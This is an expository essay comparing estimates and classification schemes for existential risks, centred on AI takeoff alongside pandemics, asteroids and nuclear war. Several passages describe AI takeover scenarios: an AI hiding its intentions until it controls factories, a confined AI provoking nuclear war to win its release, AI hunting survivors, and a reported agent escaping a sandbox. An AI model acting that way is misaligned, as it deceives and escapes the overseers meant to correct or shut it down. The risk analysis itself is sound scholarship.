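Ord's estimates are one person's opinion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from 169 people over about four months. Eighty-nine were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. The Institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

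Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay bonuses for accuracy, so the Institute rewarded people on long-range questions for predicting what the other participants would say. This gives forecasters a reason to take other views seriously, but it can't reveal an error that everyone shares.

The organisers asked the most extreme questions about pathogens in separate surveys before and after the main tournament, because discussing them in detail might have helped an attacker. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey, so their median is a very rough guide to expert opinion.

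The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. An article Hadshar wrote with the Institute lists many of the results alongside Ord's estimates. The table gives medians for 2100. "Specialists" means the AI experts in the first row and the biorisk experts in the other two.

| Source | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
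|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043%.

The two groups' estimates were closest for catastrophes from natural disease, which has a long historical record. Most teams started from how often past diseases had killed more than 1% of humanity, then adjusted for modern medicine and travel. The groups' estimates differed by a factor of 100 for extinction from engineered pathogens, which has no precedent.

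Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures estimates how likely people thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. For superforecasters, the result is about 18% for AI, 1.3% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural ones. These ratios are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But they suggest that even forecasters who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe thought such a catastrophe would be unusually likely to lead to extinction.

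The tournament counted only deaths. A superintelligence that took power and kept everyone alive would cause neither a catastrophe nor an extinction by its definitions, but Ord would count a permanent takeover as existential if it destroyed humanity's potential. This difference may explain some of the gap between Ord and the specialists.

### Why the two groups disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, despite the bonuses. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. They also overestimated how worried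 everyone else was.

Selection effects may have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been the ones who took the subject most seriously.

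A follow-up study had 22 people from the two extremes discuss AI for 50 to 100 hours each. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 20–25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, report that the groups understood each other's arguments by the end but had barely changed their views. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, including extinction or the death of half of humanity, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. A sceptic who expects centuries to prepare could become much more worried after learning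 that a takeoff was close.

### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025 the Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three language and mathematics benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

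Those same people were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. A person's accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their long-term views on risk. The AI results therefore count against the superforecasters' expectations of how fast AI would improve, but they don't show that the experts were right about extinction.

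Another survey after the tournament gives an idea of how much speed mattered. When participants were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because only some participants answered.) If the superforecasters' medians were one person's beliefs, that person could have given such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070 (0.225% / 1%). Becoming certain that it would arrive by then would raise that person's estimate of extinction risk about fourfold, to 1%, which is still below the experts' initial 2%.

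Newer surveys have asked about the near future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 272 experts took part and judged 18 of the risks at least 10% likely to cause such outcomes in 2025–2030. They gave a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions.

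In 2022, by contrast, the tournament's AI experts had given only a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The two results are not directly comparable, because the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. The newer figures are also hard to combine. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 89%

Few of the experts can have meant that. Many of the risks overlap, and people asked about one risk at a time may not consider what their answers imply together.

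The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel that is a closer successor to the tournament. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public about the death of more than 10% of humanity, both from any cause and directly from AI. It kept the tournament's threshold, so the panel's answers can be compared with those from 2022.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

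In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

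Willis and colleagues sort these hazards by source slightly differently from Ord. They class impacts and supervolcanoes as rare natural processes, and pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as human processes that people have lived with for decades or centuries. AI is the only hazard in their third group, new human processes that have not yet caused a global catastrophe. They put natural and engineered pandemics in the same class, although Ord thinks engineered ones are more than 300 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. A single probability for the combined class would hide that difference.

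Willis and colleagues give frequencies for natural hazards. An object about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly every ten million years, and a supereruption happens roughly every 15,000 years. They report published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. They give no number for AI, but call the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and say there is little evidence or rigorous modelling for assessing it.

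Unlike an asteroid, AI also has benefits, which matter when deciding how much risk to accept. It can make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse, so part of its danger might appear under those headings. Willis and colleagues list ways to respond to and recover from every hazard except AI, for which they write "not applicable" because nobody knows what the catastrophe would look like. That might be realistic for a misaligned superintelligence, but people could prepare for some AI catastrophes, such as an attack on power grids, much as they do for other disasters.

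Willis and colleagues describe how each of the six catastrophes could unfold and where people could intervene, rather than comparing the risks mainly by probability. They had little confidence in anyone's estimates for new or poorly understood risks, and thought that putting such different processes on one scale would obscure more than it clarified. Their approach is more useful than a comparison of probabilities for designing a safeguard, but less useful for dividing a budget between safeguards.

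They also warn that low confidence is different from low probability. Low confidence in an estimate means that new information could easily raise or lower it.

### What the ratio between two risks means

Even the natural estimates contain a good deal of judgement. A supereruption every 15,000 years means a chance of about 0.67% per century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 0.01% per century, so he must think that about one supereruption in 67 would be existential:

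0.67% / 0.01% = 67

Old ash deposits are evidence for the 0.67%, but they can't show how often a modern civilisation would fail to recover. The survival record sets only an upper limit on the total natural risk.

For AI, the whole estimate is judgement, and a single number can hide very different beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that aligning a superintelligence is extremely hard, in which case catastrophe is 91% likely, and a 90% chance that it is fairly easy, in which case catastrophe is 1% likely. The overall probability is

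0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1

This matches Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. The figure reflects uncertainty about whether nearly all takeoffs would go wrong or hardly any would, rather than a failure rate of one in ten. Research that settled how hard alignment is would move the estimate to 91% or 1%, whereas better data on eruptions would refine a rate that applies to every century.

The ratio of AI risk to natural risk also depends on the period measured. Natural risk is spread fairly evenly over time, so 1 in 10,000 per century is about one in a million per year. Takeoff risk is a step risk, concentrated in the transition. If Ord's entire 1 in 10 fell in a single year, AI would be 100,000 times as dangerous as nature in that year. Someone who expects the transition in 2027, like Lifland and colleagues, could agree with someone whose median date is 2038, like Ord, about the risk for the century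 but disagree sharply about the risk over the next two years.

Even for the same century, the published figures give very different ratios. AI is 38 times as dangerous as nature using the superforecasters' figure for AI and Ord's for nature, but about 2,300 times as dangerous using Ord's figure for AI and the superforecasters' for non-human causes. Ord and the superforecasters put AI, nuclear war and natural causes in the same order, but they don't agree on the ratios, as Hadshar writes they do. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is about five times theirs. They also rank engineered pathogens differently. Ord thinks these are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, but the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely to cause extinction.

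The ranking of AI above natural hazards is more certain than the ratio between their probabilities. Anyone who accepts Ord's total of 0.01% for natural risks would have to put AI below that to reverse the ranking, and the superforecasters' median for AI is 38 times higher. Some estimates are that low, such as Fodor's 0.0005%, which Hadshar's comparison includes. But most people who have published a number, including sceptics, rank AI well above asteroids and volcanoes.

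### Objections to judgement, and the case for it

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised estimates like Ord's in a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*. He argues that Ord lists reasons to worry about engineered pandemics, such as laboratory accidents and cheaper biotechnology, without showing that they justify a probability anywhere near 1 in 30. He also suspects that high estimates persist where they are hardest to check. Scientists can study how climate change might kill people, and the case for extinction gets weaker when they do, but nobody can study a future superintelligence in the same way.

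In Ord's table, the estimates are lowest for the risks with the best evidence. This pattern alone can't show whether the high estimates are exaggerated, because a technology that could end humanity on its first use would leave no past disasters to study.

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad makes a different objection, which applies even if the estimates are correct. Suppose that the risk of extinction is r in every century and that each century humanity survives is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries it survives is

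(1 − r) / r

If every century carried the 1 in 6 total risk that Ord estimates for this one, humanity would survive five centuries on average before an existential catastrophe. Eliminating this century's risk alone would add one century to that average, because the next would be just as dangerous. A high estimate therefore doesn't make preventing extinction enormously valuable unless the danger is temporary. Ord thinks the danger is temporary and that humanity could reach a safer state within a few centuries. Whether AI would help or hinder that is a separate judgement.

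When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody knows by how much. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, admits that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments were badly suited to existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

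Karger still thinks explicit estimates are better than none. Officials who debate a law on AI already make an assumption about whether the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely state it. When someone publishes a number, others can dispute a definite claim. He compares such estimates to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s and which are useful partly because they show how opinions change.

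Breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier to criticise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that powerful AI agents would be feasible by 2070, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, a 40% chance that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some would then seek power in ways that did great damage. Each figure assumes that the previous steps have happened, so they multiply:

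0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe at about 5%, after allowing for the chance that people would regain control. Halving each of the four figures would cut the 14% to less than 1%, so modest disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the result. Breaking the estimate into steps still lets a critic see which ones to dispute.

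Some decisions depend less on the exact probability. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of the chance that it would cause extinction differed by a factor of about eight. When the superforecasters were later asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks, they put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they considered nuclear war the larger problem overall but thought AI was receiving too little of the existing funding.

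## Sorting catastrophes by which defences fail

Ranking sources of risk by probability helps governments divide money between them, but it doesn't help them decide what to spend it on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues designed their 2020 scheme to help with the second decision. Most harmful events come nowhere near ending humanity, so they ask which defences a disaster would have to get through to kill everyone, and sort risks by how each defence fails.

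### Three defences and three labels

Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops one that has started from becoming global. Resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. Every extinction risk gets three labels, which describe its origin (for prevention), its scaling (for response) and its endgame (for resilience).

A risk has a natural origin if it begins outside human control. Otherwise the label depends on how many people it takes to start the catastrophe, and on what they know and intend:

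| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| They don't foresee the harm | Unseen | Latent |
| They foresee the harm but don't intend it | Accident | Commons |
| They intend the harm | Malicious | Conflict |

"Few" can mean anything up to about 100,000 or a million people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think most plausible risks are far from that threshold, because they need either a small group, such as a company, or a very large one, such as the population of a major power. A risk's classification can change as people learn more. Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk for decades, when hardly anyone knew it affected the climate. It is now closer to a commons risk, because people know about the damage but haven't managed to act together.

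The scaling label depends on how much damage exists when people can first react, and how it grows after that. A large risk is already global by then. A leverage risk grows in a few big steps, often through systems built to concentrate power, such as the chain of command for nuclear weapons. A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does.

There are five endgames. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could be, like a deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere. A vector risk reaches people because they carry it with them. In an agency risk, someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. A habitat risk ruins the environment people need. A capability risk removes an ability society needs, such as adapting to new circumstances, and might take thousands of years to cause human extinction.

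Three of the five examples that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify are:

| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid learning produces an AI that kills people so that they can't interfere with its goals | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |

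The labels describe a particular sequence of events, so one technology can have several sets of labels. The other two examples are both nuclear wars. One starts with a false alarm and ends in a nuclear winter (accident, leverage, habitat), while the other grows out of a conventional war and ends in a permanent collapse (conflict, leverage, capability). An engineered virus that escaped from a laboratory would be an accident. Mirror bacteria would not be a vector risk, since they wouldn't need people to carry them.

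### How a takeoff gets past response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put AI under "leverage" because they assumed that a single improvement to an algorithm sets off the takeoff. They say the takeoff could instead be "rapidly cascading", with many smaller gains adding up. The growth model described earlier fits this second description better, because a thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings and no single doubling is decisive. METR's findings at Anthropic also look more like a steady acceleration than a single jump.

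Whether a takeoff is classed as a leverage risk or a cascading risk affects how people should prepare. A leverage risk gives people few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step achieves a lot, so it makes sense to look for those steps beforehand. One might be the decision to let a new model run experiments on a company's main computing cluster. A cascading risk gives people more chances, and the early ones help most. But people can still respond too late if the cascade is very fast, doesn't look dangerous, or makes cooperation harder. All three could be true of a takeoff, since it might last only months, the AI might seem helpful throughout, and the companies and governments involved might not trust one another.

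Neither label fits perfectly, because the scheme is based on how damage grows, and a takeoff is a growth in capability, which does no damage by itself. In the race ending of "AI 2027", the economy booms until the AI uses biological weapons, so the attack may already be worldwide by the time there is any damage to react to. On a strict reading, that makes it a large risk, like an asteroid impact. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't count spotting an asteroid early as response, because no damage has happened yet. By the same rule, catching a dangerous AI before it harms anyone is prevention, and there might be very little response to an AI that hid its intentions.

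"Agency" marks the sharpest difference from a pandemic because an agent that wanted no survivors, unlike a virus, could look for the people it had missed and plan for the places they were likely to hide. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues nevertheless suggest that isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges might help against agency risks as well as vector risks. This is plausible if the agent is a terrorist group with limited time and money, but hard to believe if it is a superintelligence that could read the construction records and wait for decades.

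The label also fits only if the AI cares whether anyone survives. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator is closer to a habitat risk, because it would kill everyone as a side effect of destroying the place where they live. Refuges would fail in that case too, even though the machine would not be searching for them.

The scheme covers only extinction, so it excludes a takeover that leaves people alive under permanent control. An enhanced upload fits only if it kills everyone, which would make it an agency risk, and also a malicious one if the person meant to do harm before being uploaded. A gradual loss of control to AI fits only if people eventually die out. It might then be a commons risk that cascades and ends by removing a capability.

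### Multiplying the three probabilities

An extinction has to get past every defence, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The numbers in this table are invented, and cover one century:

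| | c | g | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-kilometre asteroid | 0.0001% | 99% | 10% | About 1 in 10 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI takeoff | 10% | 80% | 50% | 1 in 25 |

Halving any of the three factors halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which factor a given budget could halve the most times. Comparing percentage-point cuts would be misleading, because equal cuts can reduce the risk by different amounts. In the AI row, cutting c from 10% to 5% lowers the risk of extinction from 4% to 2%, while cutting g from 80% to 75% lowers it only to 3.75%.

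For the asteroid, g is close to 1 and there is little anyone could do to lower it, because an impact of that size has worldwide effects almost immediately. The money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids (prevention) and to preparing to grow food without sunlight (resilience).

A pandemic leaves more room for response because it starts small. Suppose a billion dollars could either halve c once, by tightening laboratory security, or halve g three times, by paying for early detection and respirators. Spending it on prevention would halve the extinction risk to 1 in 200,000, while spending it on response would cut the risk to an eighth, or 1 in 800,000. Resilience is harder to judge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite one researcher who favours refuges with a permanent staff and another who thinks they would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters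 already provide much of the same protection.

With these figures for AI, prevention is the best investment. Halving g or e would require outwitting a superintelligence that had already begun to act, while measures to halve c would target the companies and machines that exist before then. A reader who expects the AI to be slow or clumsy would assign lower values to g and e and find more measures worth funding to reduce them.

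However, the rule works less well for AI than for asteroids, because prevention may change which catastrophes remain. Suppose that half of the dangerous AI systems are clumsy, with a 10% chance of causing extinction once they act, and half are capable, with a 70% chance. The average is 40%, which matches the table (0.8 × 0.5). Now suppose that safety tests catch every clumsy system and no capable ones. The tests halve c, but the systems that get through have a 70% chance of causing extinction:

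0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%

The risk has fallen by an eighth rather than by half. Testing a larger share of asteroids for dangerous orbits doesn't make the remaining asteroids more likely to hit the Earth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out interactions between defences, and give the example of travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

Halving a defence's chance of failure usually costs least the first few times, so a large enough budget should cover all three defences. This is the "defence in depth" of the paper's title. Some of the budget should also go to reducing what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call risk factors, which weaken the defences but don't threaten extinction directly. In aviation's deadliest accident, two planes collided on a runway at an airport that was crowded because a terrorist attack had closed another one. The crowding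 prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, an ordinary safeguard. A regional war that ended cooperation between governments could similarly disable the safeguards on AI.

### Does "unseen" still fit?

Calling an AI takeoff unseen was slightly odd even in 2020, since Bostrom had published a book about it six years earlier. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues justified the label by saying that nobody knew of a machine learning algorithm that could behave this way. They added in a note that a risk can count as unseen when the people doing the work are largely unaware of it, even if they have suspicions or outsiders know about it.

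On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki had proposed limits for the whole industry a week earlier, with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure.

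Legislators foresee the danger too. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders arguing that if AI companies' leaders admit to losing control of the technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places the bill among calls for a pause from industry and government.

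A runaway AI takeoff is still "unseen" only in the narrower sense that nobody can say which training run or improvement would start one, or whether one is possible at all. But the general harm is plainly foreseen, so AI has moved down a row in the grid.

"Accident" is the natural replacement if the number of people involved stays small. The leading AI companies probably have well under 100,000 research staff, and none of these companies wants to kill everyone. The AI in the example does intend to kill, but the origin label depends on the intentions of the people who create the risk, and the AI's own plan matters only at the endgame. There has also been a minor accident of roughly this kind. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Introducing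 AI Futures* says that people must be open to risks that don't begin with malicious humans.

"Commons" explains something that "accident" doesn't, which is why companies carry on when they can see the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each stand to lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. A company that goes ahead without new safeguards earns 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Its own expected loss from doing so is

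0.01 × 1,000 = 10

so going ahead looks profitable. If all ten do it, the chance of catastrophe rises by ten points, and each company expects to lose 100 in order to earn 30. They would all be better off holding back, but any one that held back alone would give up 30 to save itself 10. The people outside the industry, who also stand to lose everything, don't appear in the calculation.

OpenAI gives a similar account. It says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. A company that wants its rivals to slow down has an interest in describing the problem this way. But OpenAI did pause alone, which shows that the incentive to race, though strong, can be resisted. Its proposal leaves the commons problem unsolved. Constantin points out that it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check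 compliance or describe what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

A commons risk has to be caused by many more people than work at AI companies. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish the people who create a risk from those who could reduce it. They write that when too few people work to prevent a risk, the reason is probably a tragedy of the commons, even if the risk itself is classified differently. A takeoff could therefore be an accident that happens because of a commons problem.

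The "conflict" label has less support. OpenAI writes that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A government that used superintelligence to attack a rival would be intending harm, but if it built superintelligence first for fear that a rival would do so, the danger to everyone would be a side effect rather than the aim. A small group that used obedient AI to seize power would be malicious, but the scheme would cover this case only if the victims died out.

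The remedy depends on how the risk is classified. Unseen risks call for horizon scanning and making sure warnings reach the people in charge. For accidents, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest fail-safe designs, compulsory insurance or, in some cases, giving up the technology. Commons risks need agreements. The bill combines several of these remedies. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

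The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This is a much lower threshold than the usual meaning of the term. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. A low threshold helps with prevention because it takes effect before a takeoff begins, but it also rules out useful systems that might never have caused one.

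The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect blame to make people more careful but also to encourage concealment, which can make a disaster worse. A company that found its newest model had exceeded the legal limit would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The law would therefore depend on inspectors who could detect such violations without the company's disclosure.

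### Critical systems and how failures spread

Avin and colleagues classify catastrophes by the critical systems that keep people alive, the ways a failure could spread, and the reasons people fail to prevent it. They arrange the systems in levels, from physical conditions and the planet's chemistry, through cells, organs and whole organisms, up to ecosystems and human technology. The higher levels depend on the lower ones.

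A catastrophe can spread in more than one way at once. A virus copies itself and also travels along air routes, and a computer worm could shut down power stations and hospitals at the speed of digital communication.

Their eight worked examples are an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption, a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, the sudden end of a project to cool the climate, and weaponised AI. None is an AI takeoff, although their introduction mentions accidents with advanced AI as a possible danger. The omission is significant because people can deter, negotiate with or capture the owner of a weapon, but none of these would stop an AI acting on its own goals.

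A takeoff would also be hard to add to the table. An asteroid always threatens the food supply in the same way, by filling the air with dust. A superintelligence could choose which systems to attack and how to spread the harm, using a virus, a computer worm, persuasion or several at once, and could switch if one failed. A takeoff might therefore belong in so many boxes that its position would be little help in predicting what would happen.

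The scheme is still useful for AI because it makes the targets concrete. "Agency" describes an AI hunting for survivors but doesn't specify power grids, hospitals or water supplies. Avin and colleagues list six ways to reduce risk, including making digital systems more resilient and restricting the spread of dangerous technologies. Neither of these requires knowing an AI's goals, and both would also help against human attackers. They would help most against an AI that still needed existing infrastructure to carry out its plans. None of the six measures covers building AI with safe goals.

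Avin and colleagues also divide the causes of failed prevention into those within individuals, between people, within institutions and beyond any single institution. Their main example is the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, where the authorities supervising the industry were also responsible for promoting it. The same conflict of interest would arise if AI companies checked their own compliance with the limits OpenAI proposes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would classify both cases as failures of prevention, but they have no label for what went wrong inside the regulator.

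### Boring apocalypses

The label "accident" directs attention to the AI and its makers. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, argue that researchers concentrate too much on such sources of danger and too little on the society that the danger strikes. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

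The hazard is the outside threat, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is whatever brings the two together. An earthquake is a hazard, a badly built house is vulnerable to it, and the house is exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. The formula looks like c × g × e, but c, g and e are probabilities of successive events, which someone could in principle estimate, whereas Liu and colleagues give no units for their factors. Their formula is best read as a reminder that a risk can shrink even if the hazard stays the same.

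In a boring apocalypse, weaknesses build up until a minor hazard can bring civilisation down, as in Kasirzadeh's later account of accumulating harms from AI. It might have no spectacular cause for researchers to list. Liu and colleagues cite historians who describe past civilisations as looking stable until a small disturbance toppled them.

The classification divides vulnerability and exposure by how far people are responsible for them. Some of each comes from being human and living on the Earth. The rest comes from failing to act, acting carelessly or accepting a weakness on purpose. The main example of a deliberate weakness is a nuclear force that is ready to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. The sensors sometimes make mistakes, but a force that could never launch would not deter anyone, so the state accepts some danger of an accidental war.

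Misaligned AI also appears among the deliberate vulnerabilities, although carelessness would be a more obvious heading, since its makers don't intend the misalignment. The nuclear comparison suggests a reason for this choice. A company that releases a system it can't fully control, because waiting would let a rival get ahead, is also accepting a known danger in return for an advantage. Liu and colleagues class AI as indirect in their separate list of exposures, meaning that the danger comes from something people built for another purpose.

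AI can also increase or reduce society's vulnerability to other hazards. Liu and colleagues imagine advanced AI surveillance that catches a group trying to engineer a pandemic. The same system could help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal the hidden weapons that a nuclear state relies on to deter an attack. None of these effects requires superintelligence. The three-layer scheme could describe them as risk factors, but its labels for a takeoff don't cover them.

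Liu and colleagues worry that a simple technical remedy, such as subsidising research on AI safety, can give politicians an excuse to do nothing more. A successful ban on superintelligence could have a similar effect. It would remove one hazard, but governments and companies might keep making power grids, banks and hospitals dependent on weaker AI that few people understand.

They accept that vulnerability hardly matters for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. A superintelligence with a decisive lead might be another, because it could find a weakness in almost any society. But if Luuk is right about slow physical experiments, there would be a period when an AI was already superintelligent but still had to work through machines, laboratories and weapons that people built. During that period, a power grid that engineers could run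 by hand, or a laboratory that checked every order for dangerous DNA, might delay the AI long enough for people to shut it down.

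## Sorting catastrophes within AI risk

Most general schemes give AI one or two entries alongside asteroids, wars and diseases. Researchers who study only AI have divided those entries further by how capable the AI is, who or what causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, and how people might survive. They disagree about whether a takeoff should have a separate class.

### Narrow, young and mature AI

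*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts AI catastrophes into a grid. The rows describe the AI's power. Narrow AI does particular tasks well but can't improve itself. Young AI is somewhat more capable than most people and has begun to improve itself, but isn't yet superintelligent. Mature AI has taken over the world. The columns describe which agents cause the harm: people, the AI, both together, many competing agents, or none. A scenario's row roughly indicates how long people have to prepare, and its column suggests whose behaviour they need to change.

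| Stage | Example | Whose agency |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A biohacker uses AI to design many dangerous viruses and releases them | A person's |
| Young AI | An AI confined by its makers starts a nuclear war so that they will release it to help them win | The AI's |
| Mature AI | An AI that measures human happiness by counting smiles fills the universe with pictures of smiling faces | The AI's, after people gave it the wrong goal |

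Turchin and Denkenberger expect danger to peak during takeoff, the middle stage, which runs from the appearance of the first self-improving AI until one or more AIs gain global power. A young AI has to act quickly, because its owners might switch it off or a rival AI might overtake it. It also has only crude means of attack, such as releasing a simple pathogen or provoking a nuclear war. If it could build its own nanomachines, it could probably take over without killing anyone. A weaker AI might therefore kill more people than a stronger one. The AI's final goal may make little difference at first, since even a benevolent AI would need to survive and gain power before it could do any good.

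The peak is a judgement, because Turchin and Denkenberger leave estimating the relative probabilities to later work. One of their arguments also weakens it. They think an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage over one that has to hide and fight, and could keep cooperating until it was fully superintelligent. The AI in the race ending of "AI 2027" does this, and kills people only after it has acquired factories and robots. If an AI took this path, the dangerous period would extend well into its maturity, and it would never need the crude weapons that make a young AI so dangerous.

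The grid also includes slower pathways. Robots gradually replace people in one entry, and unconscious simulations replace them in another. One column covers catastrophes that happen because nobody built a superintelligence to prevent them. Including it makes the grid more complete, but almost any disaster could then count as an AI risk.

### How the dates have held up

Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates from a 2017 survey of AI researchers. About 10% of them expected human-level AI as early as 2023, and the survey's estimate was a 50% chance of it arriving by 2061. Turchin and Denkenberger place AI that rules the world at about 2100 in their grid.

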